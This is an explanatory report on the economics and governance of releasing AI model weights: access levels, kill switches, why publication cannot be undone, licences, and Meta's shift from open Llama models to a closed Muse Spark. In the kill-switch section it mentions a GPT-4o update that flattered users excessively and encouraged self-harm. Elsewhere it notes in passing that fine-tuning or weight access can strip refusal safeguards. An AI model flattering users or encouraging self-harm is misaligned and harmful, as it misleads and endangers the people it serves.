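# Why firms, militaries and academics release or withhold AI models that cannot be switched off

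## What it means to release a model that nobody can switch off

A general-purpose AI model is a trained computer system that can do many different tasks, from answering questions to writing software. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is used in chatbots and coding agents. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns a request into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs far less, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it without the developer's help or knowledge.

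A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets others use it only through an app or a paid interface. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for download, whether or not it publishes anything else. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one example. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of a comparison by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, lists these two as the leaders of their categories on 3 December 2026. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Apertus, the Swiss national model, is an example. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes, released the weights, data and code.

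Companies often call their open-weight models "open source", which overstates what they give away. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without the code that trained them. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term. The missing code and data information matter a good deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but much less to the question of control, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter it.

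### From an app to a full download

Developers can choose from several levels of access between keeping a model secret and publishing everything. At the closed end, a company lets no outsider use the model, as Google did with Flamingo, a model for images and text. The next level is an app, followed by a paid interface (an API) through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, and then a fine-tuning interface, which lets customers train the model further on their own examples. At all these levels, the model runs on machines the developer controls.

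*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer of a model behind an API can monitor requests, limit their number, check who a customer is and block that customer at any time. The developer can also replace the underlying model without notice, which the paper counts as a drawback for users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer can patch or withdraw the model if a hazard comes to light. The table shows how these powers change with the form of release, up to full publication. Apart from Apertus, its examples come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

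| Form of access | Example | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | Midjourney v7 | Requests and outputs | Model, filters and interface | Any account, or the whole service |
| Paid interface | Claude 4 | Requests and outputs | Model version, filters and usage limits | Any customer, or the whole service |
| Interface for fine-tuning | GPT-5 | Also the examples customers train on | Also the rules for fine-tuning | Also any customised version |
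| Downloadable weights | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Download counts, but not use | Only future versions, which users may ignore | Its own download page and hosted service |
| Weights, data and code | BLOOM, Apertus | The same | The same | The same |

Fine-tuning is the riskiest of the hosted steps, since customers can use it to override a model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, acknowledges this. It also cautions that a hosting company can see what customers ask but has only a narrow view of what they do with the answers. Even so, a customised version that misbehaves is still on the developer's servers, where the developer can delete it.

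A developer loses control of a model once other people download its weights. The model then runs on their machines and sends nothing back to the developer. Publishing the training data and code as well doesn't reduce the developer's control any further, but it lets outsiders check how the model was made and, if they have the money, train a similar one.

A developer can take these steps slowly. With GLM-5.3, in 2026, Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The advantage of this order is that Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model at any point before it published the weights. This is Z.AI's own account, from a document its staff helped to write, and it does not establish how thorough the tests were.

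### Three kill switches

A kill switch is a way to stop a model or cut off access to it. Developers, governments and users can each have one, and publishing the model's weights affects each of them differently.

Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer switch the model off. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Had evaluators found the same problems in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and urged everyone to adopt it, but could not have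 forced them to.

A government that wants a closed model stopped can order one company to shut it down, and some legislators have wanted to require developers to keep the ability to obey such an order. The developer of an open-weight model can shut down little more than its own hosted service, so the government has to look for other companies to instruct, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which can remove the model from their websites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such removal as a significant barrier to casual malicious users but not to motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere or may have kept one.

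A government could also target cloud companies, because the largest models need expensive hardware that many users rent. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's biggest models, takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 upfront, excluding the servers. A government can give orders to the firm that rents out such machines. It cannot do much about a cloud company in a country beyond its reach, or about the smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1, some of which run on a personal computer. Making a published model harder to obtain and run may be worth doing, but a government cannot end the model's use.

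A hospital, bank or army that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can still switch off its own copy by stopping the program or deleting the file, as with any other software. Solaiman and colleagues note that a local copy also stays the same version and doesn't depend on anyone outside the organization, whereas the provider of a closed model may change or withdraw it.

In a joint paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply the safety and security controls that a provider would otherwise handle. They write that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

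To say that an open-weight model has no kill switch means that no one can stop all the copies. The person running a copy can still turn it off, and the phrase doesn't mean that the software resists being turned off. Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They worry mainly about people who use a model to do harm and have no intention of turning it off.

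### Why publication is permanent

A developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but that release cannot be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". This is because weights are files, and every download is a complete working copy. Its owner can store it offline, pass it on or upload it to another site, and nobody keeps a list of who has one.

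People also modify their copies by fine-tuning them, merging them with other models or compressing them to fit smaller machines, and then upload the results under new names. Hugging Face's 2026 report on open models, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. People added roughly 40,000 of them in the first seven months of 2026, or 180 to 210 a day. Some are only repackaged versions of the same model, and upload counts are a poor measure of how many people use them. Anyone trying to withdraw Qwen would have to find all of these derivatives on Hugging Face, which by its own figures (2026) held more than 2 million public models in 2025, and would still miss the copies that were never uploaded.

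Researchers have looked for ways to track copies of released models. They can hide an identifying mark in the weights, or infer from a model's properties which earlier model it descends from. Tse and colleagues judge that people can defeat both methods with some effort, though the methods make anonymous misuse harder. Even when these methods identify a copy, they don't give anyone a way to stop it.

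A published model is hard to repair for the same reason it is hard to recall. A company that hosts a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but a flaw in a published model stays in each product built on it until the builder updates that product. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, although knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data is harder to restore.

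A developer that keeps a model closed can choose whether to release it only as long as the weights stay secret. If a thief copied and published them, the developer would be in the same position as if it had published them itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

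### Licences

Developers usually publish weights under a licence, which may prohibit particular uses. Llama's licences do, as does the licence for BLOOM, which the research collaboration BigScience released with its data and code. Users agree to these terms, but the model works just as well for someone who breaks them. To enforce a licence, the developer must learn of the breach, identify who committed it and find a court with power over that person. Developers can't see how people use a model after publishing its weights, so they will presumably never learn of many breaches.

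A closed model's usage policy may be worded much like an open model's licence, but the developer can enforce it by technical means, watching for violations and cutting off the customer responsible without a lawsuit. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Llama, which was allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in its licence. They conclude that governments should worry more about who can get hold of the weights than about what the licence permits. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on an original model also do not reliably carry over when someone uploads an altered version. A release can therefore be unrestricted in practice even if its licence prohibits many uses, because the developer cannot enforce those prohibitions.

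Licences restrain commercial rivals much better than they restrain foreign armies or criminals. A large company with assets, lawyers and a reputation has good reason to respect a licence's terms.

### Who decides, and what they weigh

Between 2019 and 2026, commercial developers, defence organisations and academic or non-profit groups all had to choose whether to publish their models or withhold them, and their aims differed. A company has to earn back what it spent on training. A defence organisation wants tools that will work in a crisis, preferably ones its adversaries lack. A university group releases a model largely so that others can examine it and build on it.

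Publishing a model's weights lets competitors download the product of an expensive training run. How much the developer loses depends on how fast the model is becoming obsolete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo, another open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If a secret keeps its value for only three to six months, a developer loses less by giving away an older model, but a closed model also has less time to pay for itself.

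Foreign militaries can download published weights as easily as anyone else, and the developer cannot exclude them. Nobody can switch the model off after release, which gives developers that fear misuse a reason to withhold the weights but also gives buyers that fear being cut off by their supplier a reason to want them.

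## What a developer gains and loses by giving a model away

Economists were asking why companies give away valuable software long before anyone published a language model. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole gave an influential answer in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002). A company may gain by giving away a program instead of selling it if the release increases demand for another of its products, and the extra profit on that product exceeds the profit given up on the program. The other product is a complement, as razor blades are to razors. Lerner and Tirole thought the strategy most tempting for a company whose program had fallen well behind the market leader's, because it would give up little profit.

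An AI model has several complements, including the cloud computers it runs on, the chips inside them, paid support, and the apps that use it. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers who run them on Alibaba Cloud, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run anyone's models. According to a summary by the economists Jamison and Yu in *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026), Leisten's *Open (?) AI* (2025) finds that releasing a model can be more profitable than withholding it when the complementary service earns enough and outside developers increase demand for that service by building applications on the model. A start-up that sells only access to its model has no such service to earn money from.

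The developer may have to share the profit from complementary services such as hosting with rivals, because anyone with enough computers can host a published model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI providers. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered the closed model GPT-5 there. A developer therefore gains most from a release if it sells something that other hosts can't easily copy or already has a large share of the complementary market.

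### Other reasons to publish, and the costs

Publishing can help a company hire. Lerner and Tirole observed that programmers who contribute to public projects can show their skill to future employers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that many good researchers want to publish their work, so an AI company that forbids it will find them harder to recruit. This is a better argument for publishing papers than for publishing weights, because a company can let its researchers describe their methods and still keep the trained model on its own servers.

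A company may also hope that outsiders will improve what it releases. With Linux, the free operating system, volunteers and other companies improve the code itself. Jamison and Yu point out that people who build on an AI model mostly help indirectly, by producing fine-tuning data, finding failures and safety flaws, and showing which uses are popular. The developer can draw on this when it trains its next model. If enough people write tools for one family of models, that family may become a standard, which makes its next version easier to adopt than a competitor's.

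Finally, a free model can hurt a rival that charges for a similar one. The rival has to lower its price or offer something clearly better. Releasing a model can benefit a company even if the release earns it nothing, particularly if the company buys AI services itself or competes with the rival in another market.

In exchange for these gains, the company gives up much of what it could have earned from selling access, including subscriptions, charges for each request and fees for customising the model. It also helps its competitors, who can study the weights, build on them or host the model more cheaply. It may face lawsuits if someone uses the model to cause harm. Its reputation could improve among developers, who tend to like companies that give them free models, or suffer if the public blames it for crimes committed with a model it cannot withdraw.

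Bostrom was mainly interested in whether openness is good for the world, rather than for the developer. In the short run he expected it to be mostly beneficial, because existing software and knowledge cost almost nothing to copy and charging for them excludes people who could have benefited. In the longer run he worried that openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, would narrow the gap between the leading developers. Whoever was ahead when very advanced AI arrived might then be unable to pause for safety without being overtaken. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals. He also thought the answer might depend on whose welfare counts, because people alive today gain more from fast progress than future generations do.

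### An invented example of when to release

An example with invented numbers shows how obsolescence affects when a company releases a model. Suppose a company can still expect a profit of 100 from selling access to its closed model. Newer models keep appearing, so this remaining profit halves every six months and is 100 × 2^(−*t*/6) after *t* months. If the company publishes the weights, it loses all the remaining access profit and gains 30 in profit from complements.

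| Months from now | Remaining access profit | Does release pay if it brings 30? | Does it pay if help to rivals also costs 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | No | No |
| 6 | 50 | No | No |
| 10.4 | 30 | Break-even | No |
| 12 | 25 | Yes | No |
| 13.9 | 20 | Yes | Break-even |
| 18 | 12.5 | Yes | Yes |

Release breaks even when 100 × 2^(−*t*/6) = 30, which is at 6 × log₂(100/30), or about 10.4 months. If release also helps rivals take 10 of profit from the company's other products, the company's net gain falls to 20 and the break-even point moves to about 13.9 months. If the model became obsolete faster, so that the access profit halved every three months, and rivals gained nothing, release would break even sooner, after 5.2 months.

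A company that doesn't sell access to its models has no profit from such sales to protect, so it releases them at once. Meta, for example, wrote in 2024 that selling access to AI models wasn't its business model.

These dates hold only if the complement gain keeps its value while the access profit shrinks. If both halve every six months, the company compares a gain of 30 with a profit of 100 today, 15 with 50 in six months and 7.5 with 25 in a year. The gain stays smaller than the profit however long the company waits, so it never makes more money by releasing the model.

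The example compares releasing the model now with keeping it closed permanently. A company that could be sure of gaining the same 30 later would do better to sell access first and release the model afterwards. In practice, waiting reduces that gain because fewer people will want to build on an old model.

Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), as Jamison and Yu summarise it, finds evidence that a company's incentive to release a model may weaken as the model approaches the frontier, where it could earn the most if kept closed. Lerner and Tirole made a similar point about software companies that had fallen behind. Habibi's finding would explain why a company might publish its older or smaller models and keep its best one closed.

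### Keeping a customer when a rival arrives

A real developer can publish a model and still sell a hosted version of it, unlike the invented company, which loses all its access income on the day it publishes. A real developer can also choose how much to publish of what a customer needs to adapt the model. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a developer that makes this second choice while expecting a competitor. In their version of November 2026, the result depends on how much a customer learns by using one particular model.

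There are three companies. The *incumbent* sells access to a model. The *deployer* buys that access and builds an application on it, such as a coding assistant. The *entrant* offers a competing model at a low price in the second period. In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee and how open to be. Openness here covers everything that makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights and a permissive licence.

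The deployer earns θ from each unit of use and pays the incumbent a fee *w*. It also spends *cQ*²/(1 + η) on adapting the model, where *Q* is the quality of its application, *c* sets the general level of costs, and η is the incumbent's openness. Its most profitable choice is

*Q* = (1 + η)(θ − *w*) / 2*c*

A lower fee and greater openness therefore both lead to a better application. Users respond to quality, so the application also gets more use.

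In the second period the deployer can stay with the incumbent's model or switch to the entrant's. Its staff have learned how the incumbent's model behaves, which makes further work on that model cheaper by a factor of 1 + *kQ*₁, where *Q*₁ is first-period use and *k* is the strength of the learning. In the basic version of the economic model, this experience doesn't help with the entrant's model. But anything the incumbent published in the first period, such as tools and configurations, makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, by a factor of 1 + η₁. If the fees are the same, the deployer stays when *kQ*₁ is at least as large as η₁.

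Openness thus benefits the incumbent by encouraging use, but it also makes it easier for the deployer to switch. Xu and colleagues show that only three strategies are worth considering. In *Harvest*, the incumbent is fully open, charges the high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. In *Defend*, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. In *Dominate*, it charges the low fee. The deployer then uses the model more and gains more experience with it, so the incumbent can be more open without losing the deployer.

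Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with made-up values: θ = 5, *c* = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. The table shows what their formulas give for these values.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Most profitable strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Supplier in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.192 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Entrant |
| 0.192 to 0.237 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Incumbent |
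| 0.237 to 0.267 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.14, rising to 1.5 | Incumbent |

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by making its model almost closed. At *k* = 0.1 it would have to limit openness to 0.14. The deployer would then use the model so little that the incumbent would earn 6.8 over the two periods, against 7.8 from Harvest. Once *k* passes 0.192, the incumbent gains more from keeping the deployer than it loses from reduced use, so it cuts openness from 1.5 to 0.32. Openness then rises with *k*, because a deployer that learns more from each unit of use is harder for the entrant to win over. At *k* = 0.237 learning is strong enough to make the low fee worthwhile, and openness jumps to 1.14.

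A developer may therefore become less open as its customers grow more attached to its model, then more open as that attachment grows further. But if a developer owns the deployer, and the deployer can use only its owner's model, the developer has no customer to lose, and in the theoretical model it chooses full openness. This resembles the complement argument, with the application as the complement.

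Xu and colleagues also use the model to examine what would happen if a government required full openness. Nothing changes under Harvest, and welfare rises under Defend. Under Dominate, the incumbent was charging little to build up the experience that would keep the deployer. Full openness makes the deployer leave anyway, so the incumbent raises its fee. With the same made-up values and *k* = 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The quality of the application falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises only from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. Welfare falls overall, which Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap".

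By their formulas, the loss in this case is about 3% of total welfare, and the trap exists only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range they study. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also partly useful with the entrant's model. It is a reason to ask how developers would change their prices under an openness rule, but it is hardly a general argument against such rules.

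Another limitation is that Xu and colleagues let the incumbent set the price of the hosted service regardless of how much it discloses. When a developer publishes weights, other companies can host the AI model and undercut a high fee, as the 16 providers of DeepSeek-V3 could. Harvest would then earn less than in their model. The argument works better for things a developer can hold back while still charging for access, such as tools and training recipes.

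### What developers' choices suggest about their motives

Jamison and Yu looked for these motives in what developers had done. They collected monthly data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI. For each model, they counted the developers on Hugging Face who built on it each month. They also took its price and its score on an index of intelligence tests from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models.

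They also gave each model an openness score, the average of six marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. The marks cover its weights, its licence, information about its training data, information about its architecture, how easily people can fine-tune it, and how easily they can run it. All the models got full marks for weights. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.916, and DeepSeek's much larger R1 scored 0.416. Size explains part of the difference, because a model loses marks if few people have the hardware to run or fine-tune it. The score therefore depends on a model's size as well as on what its developer chose to disclose.

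Their adoption equation relates a model's share of developers to its quality, openness and price:

log(model's share ÷ share using none of the models) = 11.1 × quality + 6.5 × openness − 14.9 × quality × openness − 0.13 × price + other terms

Jamison and Yu couldn't observe how many developers used none of these models, so they assumed the whole market was 1.5 times as large as the part they could see. The other terms account for differences between companies and between months, whether the model follows instructions, and how many developers built on it the month before.

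The effect of openness on adoption depends on how good the model is, because of the term that multiplies quality by openness. For the median model, with a quality of 0.169, more openness goes with more adoption. The effect falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43 and is negative for the best models in the data, which reach 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models need so much hardware that most users run them in the cloud anyway, so openness is less useful to those users. They do not test this interpretation.

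In a further equation, having a hundred more developers build on a company's current model is associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the quality of its next one, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large gain, since the average model scores about 0.25. But the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models, and its statistical support is weak. The link might also not be causal, because a company with more money might both attract more developers and train a better successor.

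Jamison and Yu assume that each company increases openness until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, counting both the adopters it wins now and the better model it can build later. They preliminarily estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. On this reading, companies publish mainly because they expect a larger and better-informed community to improve their future models.

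Jamison and Yu inferred the costs in this estimate from how open companies had chosen to be, rather than taking them from company accounts. They assumed that each adopter was worth 2.5 units of immediate value and calculated which costs would best explain those choices. They then held those costs fixed and estimated the immediate value again, together with a long-run value. The new immediate value was 0.03, far below 2.5. They stopped after one round because repeating the procedure until the assumed and estimated immediate values agreed made the calculation unstable. When they started from 1 or 5, the estimated long-run value ranged from 0.05 to 3,449, but in both cases they still needed a long-run benefit to explain the companies' behaviour.

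The study gives some support to the idea that immediate income does not explain why companies publish, but the "less than half" figure depends too much on these assumptions to be used as a measurement. The final equation also includes only two reasons to publish, present income and better future models. It has no separate term for other motives, such as attracting researchers, pleasing the company's government or damaging a competitor.

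Jamison and Yu found a clear positive immediate return only for Qwen, which fits a company that also sells cloud services. They could not distinguish the return from zero for DeepSeek, Meta or Mistral. Their data include no closed models, so the study cannot show why Anthropic or Google keep their leading models to themselves.

### A fifth of the use and a twenty-fifth of the revenue

Open models are often said to account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) attributes these figures to Mozilla's 2026 report, although Mozilla's announcement of that report puts usage at roughly a third. Nagle and Yue had published both figures in November 2025. They studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and found that open models handled 20.67% of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage, and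 brought in 4.18% of revenue.

Price explains most of the difference. Weighted by use, open models cost about 16% as much as closed ones, so their fifth of the tokens brings in about 4% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by its lowest listed price. For one week of September 2025, they estimated revenue of $76,000 for DeepSeek's models and $2.7 million for Anthropic's.

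OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market that Nagle and Yue studied, which excludes subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its customers want to switch easily between models, so they may be unusually willing to try open ones. OpenRouter also has no record of anyone who runs an open model on their own machines, or of large companies that buy directly from a closed provider.

The usage figure is also out of date. By June 2026, open-weight models handled 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that the investor Tomasz Tunguz could classify as open or closed. On a similar service that the cloud company Vercel runs for business applications, open-weight models rose from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June, when they accounted for under 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that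 they reached 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending in July. OpenRouter and Vercel have different groups of customers, so the figures do not form a single trend. They do suggest that open models now handle much more than a fifth of the work on such services but still bring in far less money per token than closed models.

Even the 4% overstates what developers received. Nagle and Yue credited each model's revenue to the company that trained it, but customers pay the company that hosts it, so DeepSeek may get nothing when another firm hosts DeepSeek-V3. The figures also leave out what a developer earns from chips, advertising or other products because of the release. They therefore show that selling access to an open model is a poor business, as the complement argument implies, but not that publishing was a mistake. A company that had kept a mediocre model closed might have found few buyers.

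Nagle and Yue found that customers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and better on the tests in the study. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, suggests several reasons, including trust in established brands, ignorance of newer models and the contractual assurances that closed providers can offer. He gave Eastwood another reason in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, saying that customers build a great deal around a closed model and that moving away is expensive at first. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of attachment, which gives the developer of a good closed model a reason to keep it closed even when free models are nearly as good.

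### Harm that the developer does not pay for

A company deciding whether to publish a model has no financial reason to count harm to other people unless it expects to pay for it. Suppose the invented company's release would also cause 50 of harm to people who neither sell nor use the model, such as fraud victims. If this harm costs the company nothing, release still pays after 10.4 months. If lawsuits and a damaged reputation cost it 10, release pays only after 13.9 months, the same as when rivals gained 10. If they cost it 30 or more, release never pays.

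The economic models described here leave this harm out. Xu and colleagues calculate welfare as the profits of the two developers and the deployer plus the benefit to the application's users. They acknowledge that a full evaluation of an openness rule would have to include its effects on safety. Jamison and Yu's cost of openness represents imitation and other help to competitors. Neither economic model can be used to judge whether releasing an AI model is good for society if the release might help someone commit a serious crime.

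The law may hold developers liable for only a small part of such harm. A victim would have to find out which model the criminal used and then show that its developer was responsible, even though someone else ran it and may have altered it. Some laws also make release more attractive. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts "open-source" models from some of its rules, and *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how the definition of that term affects what developers choose to release.

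Many of the benefits of releasing a model also go to people other than its developer. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better. They extrapolated from a small marketplace and ignored the cost of switching, but most of any such saving would go to customers. A company that considers only its own profit could therefore withhold a model that would do more good than harm, as well as publish one that would be harmful on balance.

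Bostrom's long-run worry also involves a risk that the company releasing a model bears only in part. In Jamison and Yu's account, a company publishes now so that it can build better models later. If its competitors also learn from the release, the gap between the leading developers narrows, and each has less time to spend on safety before another overtakes it.

Liability and reputation also restrain a developer less after a release than before it. Once the weights are public, a lawsuit or scandal can only make the developer more careful with its next model.

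## Meta: free Llama models, then a closed Muse Spark

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its money from advertising. Between 2023 and 2025 it gave away the weights of its main language models, the Llama family, while OpenAI and Google kept their leading models closed. In April 2026 Meta kept a new model, Muse Spark, on its own servers and did not release the weights. By October it was publishing some models and selling access to a better one.

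| Date | Model | What outsiders could get | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights, for approved researchers | No commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights | Free, but the largest companies need permission |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Weights | The same |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Weights | The same |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's apps, and an API for selected partners | Closed |
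| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Meta's subscription products | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights | Free for many developers, with limits on selling access |

### A leak, then a policy

Meta sent the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copies from spreading. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

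After the leak, Meta could no longer control that model, but it could still have kept the next one private. In April 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that openness made commercial sense because Meta did not sell cloud computing and would gain if the whole industry adopted the tools it used. Three months later Meta published Llama 2 and allowed companies to build products on it.

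In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, named for its 405 billion weights. Zuckerberg called it the first open model to reach the frontier. The same day he published a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which remains Meta's fullest explanation of why a company would give such a model away.

### Zuckerberg's commercial argument

The letter describes benefits to the world, such as spreading power more widely, and makes three claims about why publication is good for Meta.

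Zuckerberg wrote that Meta did not sell access to its models, so publishing them did not reduce its income the way it would reduce OpenAI's. This is the complement argument, with Meta's apps and advertising as the complement, and it was largely true in 2024. But a year earlier, he had told investors that cloud companies reselling Llama should pay Meta a share of what they earned, which he hoped would become meaningful income in the long run.

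Zuckerberg also wanted Meta never to depend on a rival's technology. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024) quotes his complaint that Apple taxes developers, applies arbitrary rules to them and blocks some of their products. Meta reaches many of its users through iPhones, so it has to accept Apple's terms. He feared Meta would be in a similar position in AI if only its competitors had good models.

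Zuckerberg argued that if Meta trained a model and kept it to itself, the model would fall behind, because nobody else would write tools for it or design chips to suit it. He compared such a model to the closed versions of the Unix operating system, which lost out to Linux.

Finally, he argued that publishing a model does not surrender a lasting lead, because he expected strong competition to keep any one model only slightly better than the next best. His argument is most convincing for rivals at the frontier, who already have something similar. A company that could not afford to train a 405-billion-weight model gains much more from a free one. The argument also requires Meta to keep producing competitive models, since few people will adopt a standard that is falling behind.

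Zuckerberg had given investors similar reasons for releasing models openly in February 2024. He said that outside scrutiny made open models safer and cheaper to run, that a common standard made it easier to bring other people's inventions into Meta's products, and that researchers liked working for a company that published. He added that competitors would still lack Meta's data and apps.

Meta got at least one of these benefits. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a free program for running the first LLaMA on ordinary computers. More than three years later Meta listed it among the programs that can run Muse Spark Open. But llama.cpp also runs models from Alibaba and many others, so Meta would probably have had much of this benefit even if another company had published the models instead. Jamison and Yu's estimate for Meta is also inconclusive.

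Outsiders offered less flattering explanations. *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), an AFP article published in The Star, reported doubters' view that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to break up the market with a free model. Time observed that free Llama models had put competitors under financial pressure. Zuckerberg himself promoted Llama on price, writing that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. These motives are compatible with the ones in the letter, because a company that earns nothing from selling access to its models can reduce competitors' access income without losing any of its own.

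### The clause about very large companies

Llama's licences let most companies use the models for free, but the biggest ones have to ask Meta first. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, as under the others, a company needs a separate licence if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Meta released that version. Meta can refuse this licence at its discretion.

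Under the clause's wording, Google would need permission to use Llama even in a product with ten users, because its other products have billions. A start-up that builds on Llama and later reaches a billion users keeps its rights to the version it started with. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a summary for companies tracking such terms, wrongly describes the clause as applying once a product built on Llama passes 700 million users.

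The clause let Meta publish its weights to millions of developers without offering the same terms to Google, Apple or ByteDance (TikTok's owner), which compete with it for users and advertising. It also gave Meta something to bargain with when it asked cloud companies for a share of their revenue. Meta didn't necessarily want to keep every large company out, and Microsoft was its launch partner for Llama 2.

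The user threshold gave Meta little protection against other AI developers. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, well under the threshold, and Anthropic and DeepSeek had even fewer. The Llama 2 licence also banned using the model or its outputs to improve other language models, a restriction aimed at such companies. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 and instead asked developers to put "Llama" in the names of the resulting models.

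No licence could stop competitors from learning how Llama worked. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in January 2024 that their first language model largely followed Llama's detailed design. A year later DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on outputs from its own R1 and published them as part of the R1 family. Meta had invited this sort of reuse, which helped a competitor attract attention.

### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

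Zuckerberg signalled the change on 30 July 2025, in an essay about what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

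He gave investors a second reason on the same day. He said some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could use them, and he wondered whether publishing such a model would mainly help competitors. The concern follows from his earlier argument, since Meta wanted many outsiders to use and improve its models. Fewer people can afford to run a larger model, so Meta gets less help from releasing it, while well-funded rivals can still study it or build on it.

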